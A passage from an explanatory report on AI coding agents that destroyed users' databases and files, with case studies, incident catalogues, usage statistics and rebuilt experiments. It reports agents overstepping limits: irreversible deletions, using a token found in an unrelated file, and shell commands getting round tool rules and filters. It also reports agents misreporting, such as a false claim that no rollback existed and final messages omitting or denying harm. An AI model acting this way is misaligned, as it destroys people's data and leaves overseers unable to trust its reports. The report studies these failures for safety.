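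The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the user accounts, reviews and likes. The blog post and API key tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them. It all took about ten minutes.

The agent had the rights its owner had given it, and Antipov mentions no safeguards such as a separate test database, a restricted role or manual confirmation. A filter on command text would have needed an unusual rule to block the command, which contains neither "drop" nor "delete" and does no damage when run against an empty database.

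The agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was to blame. Backups and copies elsewhere restored part of the content, and the developer had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest.

Prisma has since treated this kind of loss as a fault in its own design. On the same day as Antipov's report, Madden (2026) announced in the company blog post *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. The post promotes a new release, but the change removes this route to data loss entirely, which instructions to an agent cannot do.

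### Links into live files, September 2026

In the most recent case, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. Its source was a Reddit post that the developer has since removed.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises how the files were lost. The developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyses historical stock option prices. Most of the jobs went well. One involved rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere. Programmers use them to give a test environment the real data without copying it.

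Deleting a junction removes only a pointer to a folder, but deleting the files inside it removes the originals, because the junction holds no copies. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so a cleanup meant for a disposable environment also deleted working files.

The exact command is not public. On a typical setup, the agent would have had the developer's own permissions, which cover both the test folder and the places the junctions led. A rule limiting deletions to the test folder could also have failed unless it resolved each junction to its target, since every file's path would have begun with the test folder's name.

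Git should have made it possible to restore the files, but the deletion also damaged Git's stored history beyond recovery. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. It is unclear from either report whether any of the files were recovered.

### The five losses side by side

| Case | What the user wanted | Route of the deletion | Access the agent used | Guards | Recovered |
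|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No changes during a code freeze | Commands against a database shared with the live site | The agent's own connection | Written warnings | Yes, by rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Removal of duplicate cloud resources | `terraform destroy` with an old state file | The owner's AWS access | Owner watching; automatic approval | Yes, by AWS staff after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | Request to Railway sent from the shell | A token found in an unrelated file | Written rules; undo only in the dashboard | Yes, by Railway, after about three days |
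| Supabase and Prisma | Reworked web pages | Prisma command with the live database as scratch space | Direct connection to the live database | None reported | In part |
| Windows junctions | Software repairs and a rebuilt test environment | Cleanup that followed links into live files | Probably the developer's own account | None reported | Git history lost; files unknown |

None of the accounts mentions a dedicated deletion tool. Where the method is known, the agent deleted the data through the shell, so an approval prompt on a tool like the web shop's `delete_rows` would not have appeared.

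In several cases, the command was unremarkable. `terraform destroy` would have been right for a different state file, the Prisma command for a different database address, and the test environment cleanup for folders without junctions. A reviewer could have approved any of these after reading it in full, as Grigorev did. The PocketOS command, by contrast, was plainly an instruction to delete a volume that nobody wanted to delete, so a prompt showing that one line would have given Crane a fair chance to stop it.

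The recoveries depended on copies that the agent could not access. AWS and Railway each held one that the customer could not see or delete. PocketOS's own backups were deleted with the volume, and on the Windows machine the agent could delete the Git history as well as the files it was meant to protect. Grigorev waited a day for his copy and Crane waited about three days, and neither knew at first whether one existed.

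### How far to trust a case report

A single well-documented case proves that a mechanism is real. Railway confirmed the claim in Crane's post that one request could delete a volume immediately, and published the same command, so that claim holds even if other details in the post are wrong. The Prisma case rests on one developer's post, but the behaviour involved is easy to test, since the tool empties any database that its user names as disposable.

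The five accounts are not equally well supported. Replit's chief executive and Railway both confirmed losses that embarrassed the two companies. AWS has not independently confirmed Grigorev's account, but the account is detailed and he takes most of the blame, which makes it more credible than a complaint would be. The other two come from anonymous posts that reporters retold, and one of those posts no longer exists. Both are plausible but should carry less weight.

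Retellings also introduce errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent at PocketOS found an AWS key, though both companies involved say it was a Railway token. The error matters for lessons about credentials because AWS and Railway limit them in different ways. Crane's post also lists other Cursor accidents second-hand, including one in which a user lost a dissertation while asking for help with duplicate articles. Such a list helps investigators find cases, but each case needs its own first-hand source.

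Wang and colleagues tried to trace 253 reported incidents back to the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Outright inventions seem to be rare, but about three records in ten contained some mistake.

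Victims are also poorly placed to describe recovery because they write soon after the loss. Crane's account of his losses was accurate when he posted it but out of date a day or two later. Lemkin's first messages, which repeated the agent's claim that no rollback was possible, also became outdated.

The agents' own explanations are the weakest evidence. After the Replit deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and, according to Tom's Hardware, it scored the catastrophe at 95 out of 100 when asked to rate itself. When Crane questioned the PocketOS agent, it listed the rules it had broken, starting by admitting that it had guessed. Crane presents this as a written confession and as proof that he isn't speculating about how agents fail.

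But a language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation, which now includes an accusing question and evidence of a disaster. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation whether or not it describes what led to the command. Replit's agent made its false statement about the rollback in the same kind of conversation. An agent's statement about the state of a database or file is more useful than one about its motive, because only the first can be checked. The Prisma agent's report of the damage, for example, turned out to be right. The record of the commands the agent ran, in order and with their output, is much better evidence than its explanation, and Crane's post is valuable mainly because it includes the command.

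Case reports are least useful for ranking causes. The loss at PocketOS depended on an agent trying to delete a volume, a token being stored in a file, that token having the broadest possible permissions, and the interface having no undo. Crane emphasizes the roles of Cursor and Railway, Abdelwahab emphasizes how the agent interpreted its task and chose the token, and Crane's critics emphasize the access he had left exposed. Each names a condition without which the data would probably have survived.

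A single loss cannot show whether a better model would have avoided it. Crane emphasises that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship, and the Prisma loss involved a newer model, so using the strongest model available did not prevent either accident. It may still have made accidents rarer. Testing that would require putting the same agent in the same situation many times, then removing one condition at a time.

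## Incident catalogues and usage data: how often harm occurs

Five well-known cases can show how an agent loses data, but not how often this happens. Researchers have collected hundreds of agent incidents, and the collections give a fairly consistent picture of what goes wrong when an agent does harm. Anthropic has measured what agents do in everyday use. Neither the collections nor Anthropic's figures give the chance that a session ends in lost data.

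### Four collections of incidents

Two of the collections draw mainly on GitHub issues, which are public posts where users report problems to a program's maintainers. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file misuse, 205 of them GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of software flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They found confirmed harm in 158 reports. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and the remaining 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused damage.

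They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. People tend to accept labels they are shown, so some of the agent's mistakes probably remain.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started from whole issue trackers, collecting 16,586 issues on 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to select 789 that seemed to describe a safety failure. Three people read those and confirmed 547, excluding setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had disrupted nothing. Two of the readers had agreed almost perfectly with the first author on trial sets of 30 and 39 issues. The readers saw only the issues the models had selected, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the collection may underrepresent poorly documented incidents. It also excludes attacks, because they looked only for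 harm during ordinary work.

The other two collections cover agents of every kind. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and the press. They merged reports of the same event, which reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. The events became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record links to a source and quotes from it. One curator settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records, so Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the two agreed independently.

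The researchers who run this registry work at Anaconda, a software company, and the project page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. They declare that their employer sells security products for agents and that this creates a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling events. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. Because each record quotes its source, outsiders can check the recorded events more easily than they can find missing ones.

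The fourth collection is the ROGUE-AI catalogue, which Wang and colleagues compiled to choose incidents to rebuild. In six rounds of web searches, their agents found 253 incidents first reported since January 2025. Of these, 244 passed the source check, 76 of them after a correction. Of the 244, 199 were eligible. The main requirement was that an action the agent itself chose had caused the harm. Only 29 of the 199 rest on news reports alone.

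Two language models from different companies labelled the incidents, and a third settled the 134 they disagreed on. One of the researchers then checked 30 random incidents and agreed with all their labels for attacker and cause. Finding no errors in 30 incidents is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

The collections overlap, so some of their agreement comes from counting the same events. The Replit deletion appears in both the registry and the ROGUE-AI catalogue, and both GitHub studies rely heavily on complaints about Claude Code.

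### How much of the harm is lost data

Three of the collections count deletions or data loss:

| Collection | Events counted | Deletion or data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 207 reports with harm or a demonstrated attack | 39% involved deletion |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures in ordinary work | 170 (31%) led to data loss |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 incidents with harm in real use | 32 (44%) led to data loss |

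The shares are similar but measure different things. Zhong and colleagues studied only files, so they could not have found an agent sending money to the wrong person. In their data, writing to files was even more common than deletion, at 44%. Typical cases were source files replaced with placeholders and files cut to zero bytes. Destructive operations may account for as much as 83% of these reports. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets.

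The 40% of known outcomes that nobody could fully repair may likewise include leaked secrets as well as vanished files.

The GitHub issues include failures that damaged no data, such as an agent claiming to have fixed a bug it had not touched. These lower the share of issues that involve damaged data. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 134 issues as destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that permanently delete something without authorization. They counted data loss separately and found it in 170 issues. Data can also disappear through corruption or a careless edit. The most common label was breaking an explicit instruction, with 221 issues.

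They rated 326 of the 547 issues as high or critical in severity. Of these, 176 were high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of work, and 150 were critical, meaning the harm was immediate and irreversible. Not all of the critical issues involved destroyed data. One was an unnecessarily large cloud database that cost its owner $2,400 over six months.

In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, data loss was the most common harm in real use, ahead of data disclosure and agents breaking out of their confinement, which had ten incidents each. The most common cause, in 23 of the 72 incidents, was a wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder. The second, in 21, was unchecked authority, where an agent took a serious step that a human organisation would have limited or asked someone to confirm.

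Lost data is the most common or second most common kind of harm in all three sets of incidents. Its share depends on what the researchers chose to count, so an average of the three figures would not describe any of the sets. The registry cannot be used to determine the share, because public sources contain too little information about whether damage was reversible for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it.

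### Which guards failed

Zhong and colleagues also looked for the causes of all 290 reports. Their counts are the best available evidence on how the usual guards fail:

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The harness's fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| Shell commands got round rules on dedicated tools | 77 |
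| The model ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
| A command filter misjudged what a command would do | 52 |
| A sandbox fitted the work poorly | 41 |
| An approval prompt did not make the effect clear | 31 |
| The model followed injected instructions | 21 |

The 77 reports of shell commands bypassing rules are the most direct evidence that restricting one tool fails when the agent can reach the same data through another. Agents blocked from reading a file with the dedicated tool printed it in the shell, and agents blocked from using the dedicated deletion tool ran `rm`. The count includes reads and writes as well as deletions, and some of the reports describe a loophole that had not yet harmed anyone.

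Filters missed some ways of deleting files, and attackers found arguments that turned permitted commands into file writes or arbitrary code execution. Sandboxes failed at first mostly because they were inconvenient. They blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and the harness repeatedly offered to run the blocked commands outside the sandbox, which pushed users to switch it off. Even inside a working sandbox, agents could still delete the project files they had permission to edit.

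Strict rules can also lead to data loss when users turn them off to get a task done. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the 290 reports, the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of actions to 105. A report typically involves both a model that chose badly and a guard that failed to stop it, and often a user who had stopped checking the agent's actions, so dividing the blame into percentages would make little sense, just as it would for PocketOS.

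The counts also do not show how often each guard fails. A user whose sandbox stopped a deletion has no reason to file an issue. If a filter blocked 10,000 bad commands and missed 52, the public record would contain only the 52. The registry has the same gap, since the sources for 390 of its 487 records contain no usable information about how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to draw conclusions about which controls work. For the same reason, the lower count for sandboxes (41, compared with 52 for filters) does not show that sandboxes work better.

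### Accidents and attacks

Kumar and colleagues separate harm that a real person or organisation suffered from a demonstration that such harm was possible. A researcher who tricks a commercial assistant into leaking a test file has shown a real weakness, but nobody has lost anything. They also record how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
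| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that came out through responsible disclosure to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm. That share depends mostly on how many flaws and demonstrations the registry contains, because those two groups account for 285 records but only five cases of harm.

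In a narrower group of 336 records, a system built on generative AI itself took the harmful action, and 81 of these records (24%) involved actual harm. The largest single source, the independent security research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving actual harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources, so agents could look more harmful just because one prolific researcher published less.

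The ROGUE-AI catalogue also mixes incidents that caused harm in real use with others. Prompt injection and related attacks account for 82 of its 199 incidents (41%), but only two of the 72 with harm in real use (3%).

The two catalogues differ on how often an attacker was involved. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 harmful incidents (86%). In the registry's narrower group, 34 of the 81 harmful records (42%) are failures without an attacker, and 44 are attacks in real use.

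The gap is probably due partly to which incidents each source includes. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, and they put attack campaigns known from threat reports into a separate group of ten. The registry lists misuse among its triggers, so it can include a criminal who uses an agent against other people. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed with them in 66 cases about whether there was an attacker. Even if the first labels were wrong in the other six, 56 to 68 of the 72 incidents would have no attacker.

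For data loss, the accident figures are more relevant than the attack figures. The losses in the previous section involved no attacker, and the GitHub study found 134 destructive operations without looking for attacks.

### The missing denominator

A rate needs two numbers, for example the sessions in which an agent destroyed data that its user wanted to keep and the total number of sessions. The total is the denominator, and incident catalogues do not have one. They do not have the full first number either, because a loss enters a catalogue only if someone publishes it and the researchers find and accept it:

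catalogued losses = sessions × chance of a loss × chance that it is published × chance that the catalogue includes it

Incident counts can misrepresent how risky an agent is. In a hypothetical example, agent A runs 10 million sessions and loses data in one of every 100,000, for a total of 100 losses. Agent B runs one million sessions and loses data in one of every 10,000, also for a total of 100. A's users report problems on a busy public forum, and a catalogue picks up 20 of the losses. B's customers are mostly companies that keep quiet about losses, and the catalogue picks up five. Judged by the catalogue, A looks four times as dangerous as B, although its rate of data loss is a tenth of B's.

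The same problem affects comparisons between real products. Of the 290 reports, 97 concern Claude Code, 61 Codex and 37 Cursor. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products and 50 involving OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues think such counts reflect the size and openness of each user base. Anthropic and OpenAI also add to their totals by publishing what went wrong in their tests.

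Dividing the 97 reports by a usage figure from another source gives a poor estimate of how often harm occurs. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. On that figure, 97 reports would be one for every 2,400 users. This rate is too high because the 235,000 are only a sample of users, but too low because many losses never reach a public forum. The reports also cover a different period, and not all of them describe actual harm. There is no way of knowing which error is larger.

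The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the 16,586 issues. Since an issue is usually a complaint or a request, this is the share of reports that concern safety, not the rate at which agents cause harm. Bug fixing and setup together account for over 65% of the 547 failures. This may be because these tasks are dangerous, or just because people ask coding agents to fix a lot of bugs.

Al Hasan and Biswas are inconsistent about risk. They state that their data cannot give the chance of failure per task, yet one of their headline findings is that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their evidence is that 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of the setup failures were high or critical in severity, compared with less than half of the documentation and optimisation failures. This supports the narrower claim that a reported failure tends to be worse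 when the task involves changing things. That is plausible because an agent that only writes documentation has fewer chances to delete a database.

In Kumar and colleagues' narrower group, 8% of records on agents that need approval for important actions involve actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues do not conclude from this that approval prompts prevent harm. Of the 25 records on approval-gated agents, 23 are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, so the difference mostly reflects which systems researchers like to test.

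NASA runs a system where pilots and others report things that went wrong in aviation. NASA warns that these voluntary reports cannot show how often such events happen in total or give a stable trend. The reports still help people find hazards, and so do catalogues of AI agent incidents. For example, a record of one agent emptying a database through a test command is reason enough to check one's own test configuration, regardless of how often this happens.

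### Trends

The ROGUE-AI catalogue contains 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from 2026 up to October, two to three times as many per month. This increase alone does not show that agents are becoming more dangerous.

Use has grown quickly too. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A later Anthropic study found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If people ran two or three times as many sessions, the whole increase in catalogued incidents could have occurred with no change in the number of incidents per session. If use grew faster than that, agents may have become safer while the catalogue grew.

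Nearly all the growth came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while incidents with one rose from 50 to 59. This would fit with more people letting agents work on real systems. But the catalogue's other counts imply that about 27 of the 90 total incidents without an attacker came from companies' own evaluations of their models. The largest of these, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, happened in July 2026. When AI companies publish more of what happens in their tests, the count rises even if users lose no more data than before.

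Press attention also adds to the later counts, though by an unknown amount. After a famous deletion, users who lose a database know that others will want to read about it, and journalists know what to look for. The ROGUE-AI agents search the web, so they find the incidents that people have written about.

The monthly figures in the GitHub study vary widely. Al Hasan and Biswas attached 47 failure labels to issues from June 2025, 100 to issues from July, 182 to issues from August, 99 to issues from October and 179 to issues from December. One issue can carry several labels. Agents can hardly have become about half as dangerous between August and October and then nearly twice as dangerous by December, so much of the variation must come from who was using the tools and filing issues. Labels for failures in which the agent forgot an earlier instruction or fact fell every month, from 22 in September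 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to take in longer conversations may be the reason, but they could not check because few issues record which model was running.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, examines what agents do whether or not anything goes wrong, which the catalogues don't record. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build programs on its models. Claude then used each call and the text around it to score risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. It also judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

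By Claude's ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. For privacy reasons, its staff could not read the underlying data, so they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. They also could not group the calls into sessions. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with nothing real at stake, and some safeguards may exist outside the text given to Claude. Agents that make more calls also count for more in the results.

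Even a low error rate in an automatic rater can distort a small percentage. If Claude mistook one reversible call in 200 for an irreversible one, the errors would add about 0.5 percentage points, more than half of the reported 0.8%. Mistakes in the other direction would hide some of the truly irreversible calls.

A person was involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

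That may work well when an agent is rewriting the wrong function, but it protects less against deletion, which took nine seconds at PocketOS.

Anthropic also looked at why Claude Code stopped to consult its user. In 12% of these stops it asked for a missing credential or access, and in 11% it asked for approval. At PocketOS, Cursor's agent ran into a credential problem and searched for another token instead of asking. The figures on stops don't measure how often an agent should have stopped but didn't.

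Comparing the catalogues with Anthropic's usage figures does not show whether automatic approval makes file misuse reports more likely. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. If it is on in 20% of sessions, those sessions are about one and a half times as likely as the others to produce a report, but if it is on in 40%, they are little more than half as likely. Both percentages are within the range that Anthropic measured. The comparison is also unreliable because the 290 reports cover 13 harnesses and include flaws that harmed no one, Anthropic's percentages cover Claude Code alone, and people who approve everything automatically may give their agents different work.

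### Why 0.8% is not a harm rate

Most irreversible actions are things the user wanted, so the 0.8% figure is not the rate at which agents cause irreversible harm. A company that has an agent answer its customers wants the emails sent, and a person who asks an agent to empty the trash wants the files deleted.

The figure can also miss real losses, because Claude rated the text of a call and its context, which may not show that `npm test` empties a live database or that no backup exists.

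Take two companies with invented numbers. Both have exactly the 0.8% that Anthropic reported:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Calls rated irreversible | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, unwanted | 10 | 400 |
| Calls rated reversible that destroyed data for good | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful calls in total | 30 | 400 |
| Harmful share of all calls | 0.003% | 0.04% |

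Company B's agents do about 13 times as much harm as Company A's. At Company A, the 0.8% of calls rated irreversible cause a third of the harm, so a guard that stopped all of them would prevent only that third.

Users care about the chance of harm per session or per year of work, and a tiny share of harmful calls can add up to a substantial risk over a year. If each session has 50 tool calls, each company ran 20,000 sessions. Assuming no session had more than one harmful call, 0.15% of Company A's sessions were harmful (one in 667), compared with 2% of Company B's (one in 50).

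The other two percentages do not show how many of the irreversible calls, 0.8% of the total, had a person in the loop. If 73% of a million calls have a person in the loop, 270,000 do not, and those could include all 8,000 irreversible calls or none of them. Finding out would require a joint count. Even then, "in the loop" covers many arrangements besides a person approving that particular call.

The study does support the claim that the average agent action in early 2026 was harmless and easy to undo. This does not contradict the catalogues, because even a very low rate of harm across an enormous number of calls results in many deleted databases.

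### Data that would give a rate

A useful rate would be the share of comparable sessions in which an agent destroyed data that someone wanted to keep, even if the data was restored within minutes. Researchers would need to break this rate down by whether the agent could run code, whether a sandbox was on, whether the user approved actions automatically, and whether the agent could reach credentials for live systems. They could then tell whether automatic approval makes losses more likely, and by how much.

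No single company holds all of this data. The maker of a harness knows how many sessions ran and under which settings, but it sees a command's output and not its effect on the database. A hosting company sees the deletion but cannot tell whether an agent or a person sent it. It can, however, count how many deletions its customers later reversed, as Railway could with its 48-hour recovery period for volumes. A reversed deletion is a much better sign of a mistake than a model's estimate from the text of a command.

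Measuring the rate would take a large sample. If one session in 10,000 ends in an unwanted deletion, a researcher would have to examine about a million sessions to find 100 cases, and the estimated rate would still be uncertain by about 20% either way. In practice a program would have to do the first search. If it caught 90 of the 100 real losses and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, because harmless sessions are so much more common. About eleven of every twelve flagged sessions would then be harmless, and someone would still have to ask the users or inspect their data to find the real losses.

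A survey of organisations could uncover losses that companies never make public. It is worth quoting only if it states whom it asked, how it found them, how many answered and the exact question. "Has an agent destroyed data that you could not restore in the past twelve months?" will get a different answer from "Have you experienced an AI agent security incident?", which could cover anything from a deleted database to an offensive chatbot reply. Surveys by security vendors need extra caution, because vendors benefit from high numbers and may have asked mainly people on their own mailing lists, who were already worried about security. Even a good survey gives a rate per organisation, which would need adjusting for how much each one uses agents. A firm with 5,000 programmers has far more chances to lose a database than a firm with five.

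## Experiments: rebuilt incidents and benchmarks

Incident reports can suggest why an agent destroyed data, but testing those explanations requires experiments. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the ROGUE-AI catalogue, rebuilt 96 of its incidents as experiments. Other researchers have written benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks, to measure how often agents do damage during ordinary work.

### How a report becomes an experiment

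A report usually blames something in the agent's surroundings, such as a database that the tests share with the live site. This is the hazard, the feature of an environment that turns an ordinary step into a harmful one. Wang and colleagues split each report into five parts:

| Part | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task *T* | Repair the search in a demo application |
| Environment *E* | A project under a code freeze |
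| Hazard *H* | Tests that use the live database |
| Action *a\** | Running the tests |
| Harm *h* | Loss of live records |

The report then amounts to a causal claim: an agent doing task *T* in environment *E* causes harm *h* more often with the hazard than without it. To test the claim, the researchers build two offline copies of the environment. The incident copy contains the hazard. The other copy, called the matched control, lacks only the hazard, so in the Replit rebuild its tests create their tables in a temporary database. The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is

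τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The effect of the hazard is the probability of harm with it minus the probability without it. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition rather than observing it. Real projects whose tests share the live database may also have fewer staff or older code, so comparing them with other projects would mix several causes. To estimate the effect, the researchers run a model several times in the incident and control copies and subtract the control harm rate from the incident harm rate. A model that does harm in two of three incident sessions and none of three control sessions has an estimated effect of 0.67, though three sessions of each leave the estimate very uncertain.

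Subtracting the control's results from the incident copy's isolates the hazard only if the harm is possible in the incident copy, impossible in the control, and the copies are otherwise identical. Before any model runs, a reckless script has to cause the harm in the incident copy and fail to cause it in the control. Code also checks the two copies' files, tools and prompts for other differences.

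A rebuild could pass these checks and still have little to do with the original incident, so Wang and colleagues also require that an ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard, and that each element comes from the report or a first-hand source. Builders may fill gaps with neutral details but may not add rules, hints or pressure that aren't in the report. They also avoid tool names such as `delete_prod_db`, which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model.

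After each session, code checks the files, database rows, payments and sent mail to decide whether harm occurred. This check does not rely on the agent's own account. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. Rebuilt incidents of file and database loss run in a real shell inside an isolated container, because an imitation shell would hide how commands such as `rm` interpret paths. Mailboxes, wallets and shops are simulated, and all the data is invented.

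### The Replit rebuild

Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions in the Replit incident copy. All 15 control sessions kept their records.

The average covers large differences between models. Losses occurred only when the hazard was present, but not every model caused them. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in six sessions or in 60 more when the researchers repeated the test. GPT-5.6-sol did no harm in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three, so most of the losses must have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

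### Results across 108 rebuilds

Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, some of them different versions of the same incident, and ran each condition three times with each of five models. The main runs comprised 6,439 finished sessions. The table shows the share of incident sessions that ended in harm:

| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
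|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 31% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 20% | 24% | 29% | 31% |
| Injected text | 43 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Malicious component | 13 | 62% | 49% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 17% | 21% | 21% |

Across all replications, each model caused harm in at most 1% of control sessions, which did not include the hazard. The hazard therefore accounts for nearly all of the harm in the table.

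Replicated accidents, which involved no attacker, caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, although the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one percentage point. Malicious components, such as a skill whose installer does harm, caused the most harm for every model. An agent asked to install a component is expected to follow its setup instructions, and some of these components also do harm as soon as the agent calls them, regardless of what the model decides. With malicious components included, the attacker cases were slightly more harmful than the accidents for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and clearly more harmful for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

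The wrong-target row is closest to the lost databases and folders in the case reports. Its rates vary little between models, from 17% to 21%.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes follow-up runs. In the main runs, the five current models caused the harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replications (53%), and the difference between incident and control was statistically significant in 32. The follow-up runs covered the other 51. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, caused the reported harm in 23 of these without any change to the replication. Another 16 produced the harm after the researchers allowed more turns, restored a missing product detail or removed something that was not in the report.

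No model reproduced 12 of the rebuilt incidents, and seven of those involve destructive actions or cloud operations, including a version of the Terraform deletion. The reports give the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it, so whoever writes a short replication has to guess at a history like the one at DataTalks.Club.

Some hazards cause harm almost every time. The researchers ran 15 replications 30 more times each with GPT-5.6-luna. The model deleted data in all 30 sessions where a cleanup script reached the home directory, and in all 30 where a recursive delete followed links to other folders, a mechanism like that of the Windows junctions. It never deleted the user's inbox when the harness had lost the user's instructions in a summary. An average harm rate of 18% therefore combines situations that are nearly always harmful for this model with others that are nearly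 always safe.

### How much depends on the model

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, differences between root causes explain 18%, and differences between models explain 2%. Each replication has a root cause, so the 18% is probably part of the 75%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39.

The choice of model can still matter despite the 2% figure. Among the five models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna. The 2% measures how far these fairly recent models differ on tests that range from almost harmless to almost always harmful. Including an old model such as Llama-3.1-8B would probably have raised it.

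Wang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did harm in 12% of incident sessions and one of 328 control sessions. The five earlier models did harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on the same replications. Sonnet 5.5 avoided the harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had caused it. The comparison covers only 63 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error excluded 15. The statistical uncertainty range for the 12% figure is 9% to 18%, so the improvement over the best earlier model is not certain.

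### Why the agents took the harmful step

An agent might destroy data because it did not know about the hazard, because the task pushed it in that direction, or because it knew and went ahead anyway. To tell these causes apart, Wang and colleagues cut off each of 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model choose the next step five times with the conversation unchanged, and again after each of several single edits. They counted an edit as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm by a clear margin and a neutral note of the same length did not.

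| Result of the edits | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or pressure to take it, halved harm | 63 |
| A warning halved harm whether it came early or late | 53 |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message halved harm | 32 |
| A warning halved harm only when early, or only when late | 25 |
| Removing text by a third party who was not an attacker halved harm | 21 |
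| Removing an attacker's text halved harm | 13 |
| The model kept choosing the harmful step whatever the edit | 42 |
| The harmful choice was rare when the model chose again | 14 |

A session can count in several of the first six rows. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions. The researchers conclude that in 94 of those 118, the agent had been asked to take the step or had never noticed the hazard. If the margin rests on five repeats per version, an edit passes only if the harmful choices drop from five in five to none, so 118 is probably an underestimate.

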